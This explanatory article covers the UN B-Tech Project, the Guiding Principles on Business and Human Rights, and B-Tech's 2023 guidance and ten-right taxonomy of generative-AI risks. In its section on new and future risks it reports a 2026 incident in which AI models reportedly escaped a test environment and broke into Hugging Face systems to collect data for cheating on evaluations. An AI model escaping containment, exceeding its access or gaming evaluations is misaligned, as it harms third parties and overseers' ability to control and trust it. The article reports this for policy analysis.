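# The UN Human Rights B-Tech Project and the human rights risks of generative AI

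## The UN Guiding Principles and the founding of the B-Tech Project, 2011 to 2022

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), also called the UN Human Rights Office, launched the B-Tech Project in 2019 to work out what the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) require of technology companies. The UNGPs set out what states and companies should do about the harm that business does to people's rights. They apply to every company, including AI developers, but it is less obvious how a developer should apply them when much of the harm comes from what other people do with its product. B-Tech took on that question for digital technology in general, and from 2023 for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. OHCHR cannot fine a company or order it to change anything, so the project works through guidance, meetings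 and persuasion.

### Where the standard comes from

Human rights treaties bind states and generally put no direct obligations on companies, so what companies owe to the people they affect was long disputed. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative to clarify the question, and he appointed John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), Ruggie and his team held 47 consultations and expert meetings over six years, and a draft posted online in 2010 received thousands of responses from more than 100 countries.

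The Human Rights Council, the Commission's successor, endorsed the Guiding Principles in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011. Ruggie had proposed the verb "endorsed", although it had never been used for a text that governments had not negotiated. He did so because, as the legal scholar Backer (2024) quotes him, "Verbs in UN resolutions matter for legitimacy purposes".

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) consists of 31 principles, each with a commentary, grouped into three "pillars". Principles 1 to 10 concern the duty of states to protect people against abuse by companies, through laws, enforcement and courts. The commentary to Principle 3 recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. Principles 11 to 24 concern the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights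 and dealing with any harm in which they are involved. Under Principle 12, these rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two international covenants of 1966, plus the core labour rights of the International Labour Organization. Principles 25 to 31 concern access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed.

States cannot ratify the UNGPs, which create no new legal obligations. Ruggie's text gives states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility" because current international law generally puts no such duty on companies. The United Nations nevertheless says the UNGPs are not voluntary, for reasons that vary considerably in strength. Most states have bound themselves by treaty to protect people against abuse by companies. Many have written parts of the corporate responsibility into domestic law, and companies can write it into contracts that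 courts will enforce. In a country without such laws, a company may face little beyond the "court of public opinion".

OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), a report to the Human Rights Council, described a growing number of states that had passed or were considering laws requiring companies to report on their human rights due diligence. OHCHR also tries to shape such laws. In October 2023, it published *Final Call for Alignment of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2023) while the European Union was still negotiating the directive.

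### Human rights due diligence, step by step

Principle 15 lists three things that a company needs: a public commitment to respect human rights, a due diligence process, and a way of providing remedy. Due diligence, the central requirement, ordinarily means checking for risks to one's own business, for instance before buying another firm, but here it concerns risks to other people. The commentary to Principle 17 allows a company to include this process in its existing risk management, provided that it looks beyond risks to the company itself.

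Principle 18 covers the first step, identifying and assessing possible harm. The company works out which people its activities might harm, which of their rights are at stake and how the harm would happen. It should consult those people directly, or independent experts and human rights defenders where it cannot reach them. It should repeat the assessment before a product launch, a move into a new market or a major change of policy, and periodically after that.

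The company must then act (Principle 19). Somebody at the right level must be responsible for each problem, with a budget and enough influence to change decisions. The third step, under Principle 20, is to track whether the response works, using suitable indicators and feedback from the people affected. The last step, under Principle 21, is communication. A company whose business carries risks of severe harm should report formally, and outsiders should get enough information to judge whether its response to a particular harm was adequate, which a general statement of values would not provide.

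A company with a very large value chain (all those who supply it or use what it makes) can start its due diligence where the risk of harm is greatest. Due diligence may help the company in court, but the commentary to Principle 17 warns companies not to assume that it alone will clear them of liability.

### Involvement, remedy and severity

Principles 13, 19 and 22 distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm, and what it must do about the harm depends on which one applies. The examples here come from the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the official guide to this part of the UNGPs.

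A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race *causes* a harm. It must stop and help put the harm right. A buyer *contributes* to a harm if it changes an order at the last minute without adjusting the price or deadline, and so pushes its supplier into breaking labour standards. The buyer must stop contributing, use its leverage (its power to change what the other party does) to reduce any remaining harm, and take part in remedy. If a clothing retailer's supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery work on to children in their homes, the harm is *directly linked* to the retailer's products, but the retailer has neither caused nor contributed to it. The retailer should use its leverage on the supplier, and try to gain more if it has too little, perhaps by joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how that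 would affect the people concerned. It does not have to provide remedy, though it may choose to.

A company owes remedy for a harm it contributes to but not for one it is only directly linked to, and for technology the two are hard to tell apart. The same guide's examples of alleged contribution include a company that gives a government data on internet users, which the government then uses to prosecute dissidents. Its examples of direct linkage include medical scans that clinics use to screen for female foetuses. In both cases somebody else misuses what a company supplied. A plausible reading is that the first company handed over the harmful thing itself, while the second sold a machine with a legitimate use, but many products fall somewhere between the two. Leverage does not help to classify them, because it affects what a company can do about a harm and has no bearing on whether the company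 is responsible.

Remedy can mean an apology, restitution, compensation, a fine or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. Principle 25 makes states responsible for ensuring that victims can get it, with courts at the core. Under Principle 29, companies should also set up or join complaint channels that people can use without going to court first. Principle 31 lists the criteria for a good channel, including that people must know it exists, trust it and have some idea how long the process will take. Companies should not use these channels to keep anyone from going to court.

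Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make permanent. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring people to their previous situation). A harm can be severe on one of these alone. Ordinary risk assessment weighs an event's severity against its likelihood, but here severity is the dominant factor, and likelihood mostly helps decide which harms to address first. The United Nations guide explicitly rejects any equivalent of a carbon offset, so a company cannot use the good its product does in one place to make up for a failure to respect rights in another.

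### The launch of B-Tech

OHCHR (2019) announced the project on 6 August 2019 and asked for comments on a draft scoping paper by 2 September. *Investor Alliance Submission to United Nations B-Tech Project* (2019), a reply from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, lists the four areas OHCHR had picked: human rights risks in business models; due diligence and the end use of products; accountability and remedy; and the "smart mix" of regulation and policy. OHCHR published its *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019) in November. The paper's premise was that the three pillars could clarify who is responsible for what when digital technology harms people.

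The project was meant to address both a lack of guidance and a lack of interest. In 2022, OHCHR said that government responses to digital technology had tended to be reactive and ad hoc, and were sometimes made without regard to existing standards. Some companies and investors were asking for more clarity, while much of the sector had not engaged with its human rights risks. OHCHR also cited a call for clearer guidance from a UN panel on digital cooperation as a reason for the project, but dated that call to 2020, after the project had launched. Few staff appeared in public. For a session at the 2019 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, the IGF programme listed an OHCHR human rights officer in Geneva as project coordinator, and IGF's *Business and human rights in technology project* (2019) named a consultant, Mark Hodge.

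The first products were the "foundational papers". OHCHR's *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020) applied to technology an argument that Ruggie had made about globalisation. He had traced the problem of business and human rights to "governance gaps", which arose when economic forces outran societies' capacity to manage their consequences. OHCHR suggested, by analogy, that societies "may already" be falling behind technology in the same way. The analogy explains why the office thought an existing standard was enough and did not set out to write a new one.

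The later papers followed the four areas. OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2020) dealt with harm that comes from how a company makes its money, and was written for investors and governments as well as companies. OHCHR's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covered what customers do with a product. OHCHR expected companies to examine their own practices and to influence their business partners. It also published several papers under the title *Access to remedy and the technology sector*. In these, it observed that people who have been harmed may fear for their safety if they complain, and said they should not have to describe what happened to them in the language of law or human rights.

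### Company progress and the 2022 report

Alongside the papers, OHCHR set up the Community of Practice, a closed forum in which large technology companies discuss how they apply the UNGPs. OHCHR's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (November 2021) described the companies' progress. A growing number, "but not all", had published human rights policies that referred to the UNGPs. Some were assessing particular products or major transactions. Their human rights staff were mainly trying to work human rights questions into existing product processes. Many companies had well-rehearsed procedures for responding to changes in government policy or law that threatened privacy or freedom of expression.

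That record is modest, and OHCHR described it in terms of "some" and "many" companies. The best-developed practice also concerned pressure from governments rather than harm that begins with a company's own product. For the forum's next phase, OHCHR chose themes that addressed the weaker areas: whether boards and executives act on due diligence, how to apply the UNGPs in daily product decisions and between companies at different levels of the "tech stack", and what remedy for digital harm would look like.

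By then the Human Rights Council had asked for a fuller account in resolution 47/23, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021). OHCHR delivered the report, A/HRC/50/56, in April 2022. It drew on a two-day expert consultation in March, 37 written submissions and B-Tech's work. OHCHR's addendum, *Summary of consultation on the practical application of the Guiding Principles* (2022), puts the number of submissions at 38.

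OHCHR argued that harm from digital technology mostly appears when people use it, so companies' due diligence has to begin early in product design and continue through the product's life. The report gives the example of an employer who uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff. OHCHR also counted design, development, marketing, sale, licensing and deployment among a technology company's "own activities". A company causes or contributes to harm through its own activities, so on this definition it cannot treat every misuse by a customer as harm to which it is merely linked. The office also wanted companies to consider rights beyond privacy and free expression, the two they usually think of first. For instance, AI tools in policing can lead to arbitrary arrest, and property rental platforms can change a housing market enough to affect people's standard of living.

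Contributors also criticized states, worrying that some new laws would make it harder for companies to respect their users' rights, through vague definitions, heavy penalties or very short deadlines for removing content. OHCHR said that B-Tech was developing a tool that policymakers could use to check draft rules against the UNGPs. It also noted that governments can insist on due diligence from the companies they buy technology from.

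Contributors to the report said that companies kept consulting the same few civil society organisations, which were worn out by the requests, and that companies often had no direct contact with the groups most at risk, especially in the global South. Some firms had begun to publish transparency reports, while others, including surveillance companies, were disclosing less. Submissions to OHCHR indicated that companies published too little about their due diligence for anyone to tell easily whether it worked. These findings were not based on an audit. In a further resolution in 2023, the Council took note of the report "with appreciation", wording that created no commitments.

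The project has kept adding workstreams. An article in UN Today, written after the generative AI work began, lists public webinars where technology companies learn from one another, a tool that helps institutional investors question companies about their business models, a working group of companies and civil society organisations on consulting affected people, and B-Tech Africa, for companies, investors and civil society on that continent. It also lists the policymakers' tool promised in 2022, now called the "UNGP compass" and still "upcoming". Participating companies get advice on the UNGPs and a say in discussions of regulation. They can also build goodwill, because the project publicises what they already do.

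## The 2023 guidance on generative AI for companies and states

In the summer of 2023, human rights bodies began to address the makers of generative AI directly. In *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023), Amnesty International called on developers to start rigorous human rights due diligence immediately. It cited two warnings from older technology, Meta's role in the 2017 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar and spyware that turned the phones of journalists and activists into round-the-clock surveillance devices. Amnesty argued that in both cases nobody had seriously considered the social and political effects of a disruptive technology before its release.

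In July Volker Türk, who heads OHCHR as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in a speech that generative AI companies had to meet their responsibilities under the UNGPs. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a study of how much model developers disclose, cites the speech as evidence that existing rules for business apply to these developers.

B-Tech set out its own position in a September statement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried on 18 September in *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). Most of it concerned what governments should put into AI regulation, and B-Tech added two examples of companies that had assessed AI products against the UNGPs.

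### Three papers and a summit

The UN B-Tech Project published its fuller guidance on 27 November 2023. The guidance followed six months of research and consultation, according to the project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023). The main paper, *Advancing Responsible Development and Deployment of Generative AI*, came with a taxonomy of risks to human rights and *Responsible AI and Human Rights: An Overview of Company Practice*.

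Three organisations supported the work: Shift, a non-profit centre that specialises in the UNGPs; the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings technology companies together with civil society groups, investors and academics; and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network that collaborated on all three papers. BSR's members include more than 100 of the world's largest technology companies, such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to its *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). B-Tech therefore had help from people who knew how such companies work, but some of that help came from an organisation whose members the guidance was meant to influence.

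Three days after the announcement, B-Tech presented the papers at a summit in Geneva. According to the programme in the Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit*, the full-day event was held in conjunction with the 12th UN Forum on Business and Human Rights, with speakers from companies, civil society, international organisations and investors.

Türk opened the event by calling generative AI "a paradox of progress" because it could help solve hard problems but could also undermine human dignity and rights. Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance* reports that he was worried about fakes and disinformation in the 2024 elections, and that he urged technology companies to accept a responsibility to contribute to systems of remedy. He also said that the UNGPs and the similar guidelines of the Organisation for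 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) might not be enough on their own, and that AI needed legal and multilateral frameworks anchored in human rights. This was a notable concession from the head of the office that promotes the UNGPs. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) summarises him as saying that the policy initiatives under way were mostly inconsistent and frequently gave human rights too little weight.

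Participants spent the rest of the day on practical questions. They discussed the obstacles to using the UNGPs, and what developers of generative AI should do compared with the companies that deploy it. A panel discussed how to decide which risks of a generative AI product to address first. The Global Network Initiative reported these as topics of discussion and mentioned no commitments by companies.

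### The main paper

B-Tech made three headline claims. States and companies should focus on effects on internationally agreed human rights when they try to make generative AI responsible. The UNGPs can guide governance at several levels, covering the conduct of companies across the full value chain. And if the developers of advanced foundation models carry out thorough due diligence, they give everyone else in the chain an important basis for managing risk. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products.)

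Many AI companies govern themselves by "AI principles" such as fairness, accountability and transparency. BSR finds these frameworks fragmented, both in the principles they contain and in how companies interpret them. By contrast, the UN B-Tech Project argued that human rights direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, and provide agreed norms and a language that companies, governments and campaigners already share.

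A shared language cannot settle every conflict between rights. A chatbot that answers more questions gives people better access to information, but some of its answers will help people hurt someone. No right ranks above any other. BSR handles such conflicts with tests from human rights law, which require a restriction to have a legitimate purpose, to be necessary and proportionate to that purpose, and not to discriminate. These tests rule out some choices, such as a blanket ban where a narrower one would do, but two developers could apply them in good faith and still end up with different filters.

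B-Tech divided the value chain into suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, actors in the AI system's lifecycle, and users or operators of the system. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the lifecycle includes defining the problem; collecting, labelling and cleaning data; training the model; "fine-tuning" it (further training for a particular purpose); testing; and deployment. The institute notes that different companies often do different parts. A multinational that trains a foundation model and a five-person company that builds an app on it can both belong to B-Tech's middle group, even though they differ greatly in what they know and what they can change. BSR later split this group into foundation model developers, "downstream" developers who build products on the models, and deployers who offer those products to users. One company can hold several positions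 in the value chain. BSR counts OpenAI as a supplier, a foundation model developer and a deployer.

Foundation model developers have a special responsibility because a weakness in a foundation model can reappear in every product built on it. BSR points out that retraining a model is so expensive that developers should press their data suppliers for better practice before training starts. Companies that build on these models are closer to the people affected, but many are small and lack the money or technical skill to fix a problem in the model. Some have no direct relationship with the developer and struggle to get the information they need. Good due diligence by developers would supply some of what these companies lack.

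When a company trains a foundation model, it does not yet know most of the ways others will use it. Content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another, so a developer that blocks everything potentially harmful will also break legitimate products. BSR concludes that comprehensive mitigation at the level of the foundation model may be neither possible nor appropriate. This is consistent with B-Tech's claim that the developer's due diligence is a basis for risk management elsewhere. But the other companies in the chain cannot treat the developer's assessment as a substitute for their own.

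Other institutions soon cited the paper. The UN's *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* (2024), a policy brief for a UN forum on science and technology, built on it to propose an adapted framework for AI governance. *Relevant non-binding instruments*, a handbook chapter from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation, states that no general guidance on corporate responsibility for human rights exists specifically for AI, and mentions B-Tech's recommendations in a footnote to that sentence. The statement is defensible because generative AI is only one kind of AI, but it also suggests that the Council did not think B-Tech's paper filled the gap.

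### What B-Tech asked of states

B-Tech mainly advised governments to use the "smart mix" of measures from the UNGPs, in this case regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. It also wanted policy to be coherent both within a country and in multilateral negotiations, which were multiplying in late 2023.

In its September statement, B-Tech gave more detail on what such regulation should contain. It wanted companies to consider the full range of human rights, because generative AI has so many applications, and to apply due diligence consistently to the most severe risks. It said laws should cover both the upstream supply chain and downstream end uses. A law that covers only chatbots, for instance, would miss the treatment of workers who label training data. B-Tech also asked for incentives and enforcement provisions, meaningful consultation by governments as well as companies,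 and easy, direct access to remedy.

B-Tech favoured transparency and "process-oriented" legislation, a request that reflects the concern about bad laws OHCHR had recorded in 2022. Such legislation sets out what companies must do to find and deal with risks, and requires notice, due process and non-discrimination in their systems. It is less likely to push companies into removing lawful content than a law that penalises them for each harmful output. However, a company can follow the process and still leave the harm in place, so the law's effectiveness depends largely on whether the regulator examines results as well as paperwork.

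This advice dealt mainly with how states should regulate companies. In a 2026 report to the Human Rights Council, OHCHR addressed how states themselves buy and use AI. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, OHCHR wants states to carry out their own continuous due diligence when they develop, procure, deploy or regulate AI, especially in policing, welfare, migration and military use.

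### What companies were already doing

The company practice paper put responsible AI and human rights side by side because companies often treat them as separate subjects, with separate staff and vocabulary. In September B-Tech had named Google and Microsoft as companies that combined the two. It cited a human rights assessment of Google's Celebrity Recognition API, a tool that lets other companies' software identify famous people in images. It also cited an assessment, framed by the UNGPs, that Microsoft had commissioned of the cloud and AI technologies it sells to organisations. B-Tech saw such work by companies "at the forefront of AI development" as a sign that human rights were a promising foundation for generative AI practice.

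The examples support a narrower conclusion. Celebrity recognition has one function, so an assessor can list most of its uses in advance and ask who each might harm, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. Microsoft's assessment covered a much broader field, but commissioning an assessment is only the first step of due diligence. Outsiders can judge whether a company then changed a product only if the company reports on it.

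In February 2025, more than a year later, BSR wrote that few human rights assessments of AI had been published in full, and it gave Microsoft's as an example of one that had. It also found that many companies' AI governance systems integrated human rights inadequately or not at all. BSR sells human rights assessments, so it has an interest in finding that companies need more of them. But it had also carried out several confidential assessments of generative AI products, and had seen more of this work than most outsiders.

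### An illustration: sexual images of real people

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains an image model and licenses it to a small company, which builds a photo-editing app on it. A man uploads a holiday photo of a former colleague, uses the app to turn it into a sexual image of her, and posts the result online.

Both companies should have looked for this risk before launch. The colleague is not a customer of either company, so a company that consults only its users will never hear from people in her position. BSR notes that women and children are the most likely victims of such images, so the companies should consult them. The harm is also severe by the UNGPs' test because it is grave for the person shown, can happen to anyone whose photo is online, and cannot be undone once strangers have copied the image. Both companies should therefore make it one of the first risks they address.

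The developer can measure part of the risk. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) proposes a method with three stages: identify the tasks through which a model could plausibly harm human rights, design metrics for the dimensions of risk, and analyse the results in different contexts of use. In this case, testers would ask the model to undress people in ordinary photos, record how often it complied and how recognisable the person remained, and then compare what the results mean for a public app and for a specialist product such as a tool for medical illustrators. Because the method tests only outputs, it would not show how the developer obtained its training images.

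To reduce the risk, the developer can filter its training data, train the model to refuse such requests, forbid this use in its licence and cut off customers who allow it. It should hesitate before removing all nudity, because that would hamper artists and doctors to solve a narrower problem. The app maker has an advantage because it knows that its users upload photos of real people. It can block sexual edits of those photos without affecting other companies' products, and it can open a complaint channel to people who have never used the app.

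The developer and the app maker then have to check whether the measures work. The app maker can count complaints and pass them to the developer, who would otherwise see little of what happens in the app. The developer should repeat its tests whenever it updates the model. Both should publish enough for outsiders to judge their response, although they can reasonably withhold details that would show people how to bypass the filters.

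The man causes the harm, but the UNGPs are addressed to states and companies and give him no responsibilities. His obligations to his former colleague depend on the country's criminal and civil law, which the state should have in place as part of its duty to protect people. If an advertising agency or a website had made the image, that business would have caused the harm and would also owe her a remedy under the UNGPs.

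Whether the app maker contributed to the harm depends on its safety filters. BSR gives the example of a developer that puts no safety filters on a chatbot, which users then use to create child sexual abuse material. BSR considers the developer to have contributed to the harm. By the same reasoning, an app maker that did nothing to prevent sexual edits contributed to the harm in this case. It must change the app, close the man's account and help remedy the harm, for instance by deleting the image from its servers, helping the woman get copies removed elsewhere and perhaps paying her compensation.

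It is open to dispute whether the model developer also "contributes" to the harm or is only "directly linked" to it. BSR considers mainly whether a company had adequate safeguards and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The developer could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, since BSR regards it as certain that bad actors will try to exploit generative AI, so the answer depends on the safeguards. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and tested it properly, and the man had used a new technique to get around the safeguards, the developer would probably be only directly linked and would owe no remedy. If it had licensed a model that generated nude images of anyone on request, it would look much more like a contributor, especially as OHCHR in 2022 counted design and licensing among a technology company's own activities.

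BSR's test gives companies a reason to invest in prevention. It also makes the woman's claim on the developer depend on how careful the developer was, although her injury is the same either way. The UNGPs don't designate anyone to decide whether safeguards were adequate, so the developer decides unless a court or regulator steps in.

Openly released models make the dispute harder. Anyone can download such a model and remove its refusals, and BSR accepts that the developer is then less able to know about later uses or add protections. The developer could argue that the person who removed the safeguards, not the developer, contributed to any harm. Critics could reply that the developer knew people would remove them and released the model anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they allocate responsibility along the supply chain.

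Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) argues that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping conflict with human rights law through their design and development as well as their deployment. On this view, a developer that collected people's photos without a lawful basis has itself caused a privacy harm before anyone uses the app. The people in the training data would then have a claim against the developer, but this would not settle who is responsible for the fake image of the colleague, whose photo may never have been in the data.

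Even where the responsibilities are clear, she may have trouble holding companies to them. BSR recommends a single point of contact to coordinate remedy when several companies are involved, so that they cannot blame one another. The app maker is the obvious candidate here, but an image circulating online may not show which app produced it. She would have to find that out before she could complain to anyone except the site hosting the image.

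## The taxonomy of risks to ten human rights

The main paper told companies to look for harm to people's rights. Its supplement, the UN B-Tech Project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, has an entry for each of ten human rights, with examples of how generative AI may put that right at risk.

The taxonomy is best read as a document of late 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old. The UN B-Tech Project announced it on 27 November 2023, in a notice that used the title above in one place and "Taxonomy on Generative AI Human Rights Harms" in another. The press noticed it about six months later, when Lazzaro (2024), in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, an article in Fortune's AI newsletter of 6 June, treated it as a recent report. A new upload may explain this, because the address of a copy on the document-sharing site Issuu contains a number that, read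 as a computer timestamp, gives 27 May 2024. There is no sign that B-Tech revised the text in between.

### Why "rights" and not "safe" or "ethical"

B-Tech's central claim is that the most significant harms generative AI does to people are harms to rights that states have already agreed on. If so, states already have a duty to protect people from these harms, and companies already have a responsibility to respect the rights involved, even without new AI rules.

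The UN B-Tech Project considered human rights more specific than words such as "safe", "fair", "responsible" or "ethical". Those words describe a system, and a company has much freedom to decide what they require, whereas a right belongs to a person. If a chatbot encourages someone in a mental health crisis to do something dangerous, calling the chatbot "unsafe" doesn't establish who has a complaint or against whom, while the language of rights at least identifies the person harmed. B-Tech also argued that rights set a threshold, since they concern effects on basic dignity, and that institutions and social movements already promote them and work out what they mean in new situations.

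The examples show that many harms of generative AI can be described as harms to rights, but B-Tech claims that the most significant harms are of this kind. To support that claim, it would have needed to start from a separate list of harms, rank them by significance, and check which ones are harms to rights.

The taxonomy can also interpret rights very broadly. The entry on freedom of thought includes a system that does not tell users when its training data ends, so that they form opinions on outdated information. This is a defect, but the same entry quotes the UN Human Rights Committee's view that freedom of thought permits no limitations whatsoever. If an outdated answer infringed an absolute right, most old encyclopedias would infringe it too. B-Tech wrote only that such a system "may" have a negative effect, and did not say when that effect would become an infringement.

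### The ten entries

Each entry has a short summary of why the right is at risk, quotations from the relevant human rights documents, and a list of examples, most with a source. The entries follow the order of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so their order doesn't indicate how serious each risk is.

| Right | How generative AI can do harm | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | People use it to make abusive or threatening material, and it gives dangerous false information | Traffickers generate content to lure people into exploitation |
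| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | Models reproduce the biases of their training data | Outputs show white, Western and male people too often and misrepresent others |
| Privacy | Developers gather personal data from the web and from users' prompts | A user enters sensitive information, which may resurface in answers to other people |
| Owning property | Developers train models on protected works without permission | A model reproduces an author's original work |
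| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | Systems influence people without their noticing | A chatbot imitates a human and does not make clear that it is a machine |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | False content intimidates speakers or crowds out reliable information | Harassers use fabricated stories to drive a journalist into self-censorship |
| Taking part in public affairs | Cheap, convincing fakes erode trust in politics | A deepfake draws on a politician's statements |
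| Work and gaining a living | Employers monitor or replace staff, and the industry relies on exploitative data labelling | An employer replaces workers who are in a labour dispute |
| Rights of the child | Children are less able to recognise synthetic content and errors | A pupil uses a chatbot as a substitute for learning and absorbs a biased account of history |
| Culture, art and science | Models serve some languages and cultures better than others | Speakers of a less-used language get a system that works badly for them |

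The taxonomy has 49 examples if each bullet point counts as one. Lazzaro wrote "over 50", which is also defensible because some bullets contain several examples, such as the one that covers both sexual deepfakes of adults and child sexual abuse material. The first six entries contain 30 of the 49 examples. Privacy has the most of these six, with seven.

### Enlarged, new and future risks

Generative AI makes many existing risks bigger. In *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), the OHCHR adviser Iverna McGowan gives the example of privacy. Companies were using personal data without proper consent long before ChatGPT, but they now do so on a new scale by training models on huge datasets scraped from the internet. Similarly, officials carrying out state surveillance could always read people's social media posts,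 but a tool that summarises vast amounts of text lets them do it for far more people.

Other harms take a new form. Attackers can reportedly extract copies of training data from some models, a technique the taxonomy calls "model inversion". A chatbot can also invent a defamatory claim about a real person without anyone intending it. An older system could put someone in the wrong category, but it could not write a fluent false accusation. B-Tech did not label each example as old or new.

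B-Tech also warned of emerging risks that might turn out to be among the most serious. These included the use of generative AI in armed conflict, and systems combining several models that could autonomously spread huge quantities of disinformation.

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts a serious incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on evaluations. B-Tech had foreseen that AI systems would act autonomously but expected this to serve disinformation. The closest example in its taxonomy, AI-written material for phishing and data breaches, comes under the right to own property, which captures little of what alarmed people about the incident. The taxonomy also has no obvious place for loss of control over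 AI, though its first entry, the right to life, would presumably cover the existential risk that Türk warned of in September 2026, as reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

News reports of the incident described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", while an independent investigation detailed several human decisions about design and configuration that had contributed. Domino and Weedon also use the incident to argue that people who locate risk inside the model leave it to AI laboratories and technical experts, and push aside questions of rights and accountability. This supports B-Tech's general approach but gives less support to the taxonomy, which would not have directed anyone to OpenAI's test set-up.

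### Overlaps and gaps

The taxonomy classifies risks loosely. Weak performance in "low resource languages", those with little text available for training, appears under equality, expression and culture. Personalised advertising appears under privacy, because it encourages companies to collect more data, and again under freedom of thought. Child sexual abuse material is in the entry on physical and psychological harm, although children have their own entry. Copyright comes under property, but B-Tech bases it partly on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, which also covers culture, art and science.

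B-Tech argues that human rights are interdependent, and that one use of generative AI may threaten several of them, depending on the place, the sector and the people affected. This is convincing for a company assessing a single product. For example, a chatbot that works badly in Wolof treats Wolof speakers worse than other users, gives them less information and pushes them towards another language. The company should know about all three effects before it decides how much to spend on the problem. But the overlap makes it harder for a regulator or researcher to count incidents by category, because one incident can belong to several.

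Health, education, peaceful assembly and fair trial have no entries of their own, though parts of them appear elsewhere. Health is in the first entry, education appears mainly as children's learning, and the entry on equality mentions software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. But a reader who looks only for discrimination will miss that a trial is unfair if the court relies on an AI assessment the defendant cannot challenge, even when the software works equally badly for everyone.

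B-Tech said it had not tried to list every risk and expected more to appear as the technology spread. This is reasonable, and *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) cites a UN advisory body that called a complete list of AI risks a "fool's errand". But the difficulty of predicting new uses of AI explains missing examples better than missing rights, since the rights in the Universal Declaration have been known since 1948. B-Tech itself presented a "well-established list of impacts" as one of the advantages of using them.

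### Ranking, evidence and citations

The taxonomy does not rank risks by likelihood or severity. It presents both human trafficking and the chatbot with outdated information as examples, so a company has to work out for itself which harms are most severe. Later tools give more guidance. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* combines the UNGPs' criteria with likelihood when testing how a model behaves. BSR's 2025 assessment prioritizes the risks and identifies how each type of company in the value chain is connected to them.

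B-Tech often didn't say who does the harm, which is a more serious omission in a document meant to help apply the UNGPs. For example, it wrote that data collected from users "may be aggregated and sold" without their informed consent. The seller could be the model developer, the maker of an app or a data broker, and nobody can tell who owes a remedy without knowing which.

The evidence is also thin by current standards, consisting largely of press reports from 2023. B-Tech promised "real world examples" but worded most of them as things that may happen. Five of the 30 examples in the first six entries cite no source, including the sale of user data and the use of generative AI for state surveillance. Little other evidence was available in late 2023, but a company using the list in 2026 has to find out for itself which of these risks have materialised.

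At least three of the legal citations are wrong:

- The entry on physical and psychological harm attributes a right to "the best attainable state of physical and mental health" to Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. *Article 16* (2020), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press commentary on the Covenant, concerns recognition as a person before the law. The wording on health comes from Article 16 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, so B-Tech had the right number and the wrong treaty.
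- The entry on expression dates General Assembly Resolution 59, on freedom of information, to 1949. The Assembly adopted it in December 1946.
- The entry on freedom of thought credits a passage about coercion in matters of religion to Article 18 of the Universal Declaration. The passage is in Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966).

None of these mistakes changes what the taxonomy recommends. But the error about health matters to anyone who relies on the citation, because the African Charter is a regional treaty. For a worldwide treaty right to health, B-Tech should have cited Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The error also matters because B-Tech chose to talk about rights partly to be precise about the law.

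### Privacy, language and the environment since 2023

On privacy, B-Tech warned that the use of scraped data "may" compromise people's ability to consent. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) went further and alleged a violation. It assessed popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and DeepSeek, against human rights law, and called for a ban on standalone generative AI products based on unlawful web scraping. Amnesty relied on existing research, press investigations and companies' own documents, so the study mainly adds a legal conclusion.

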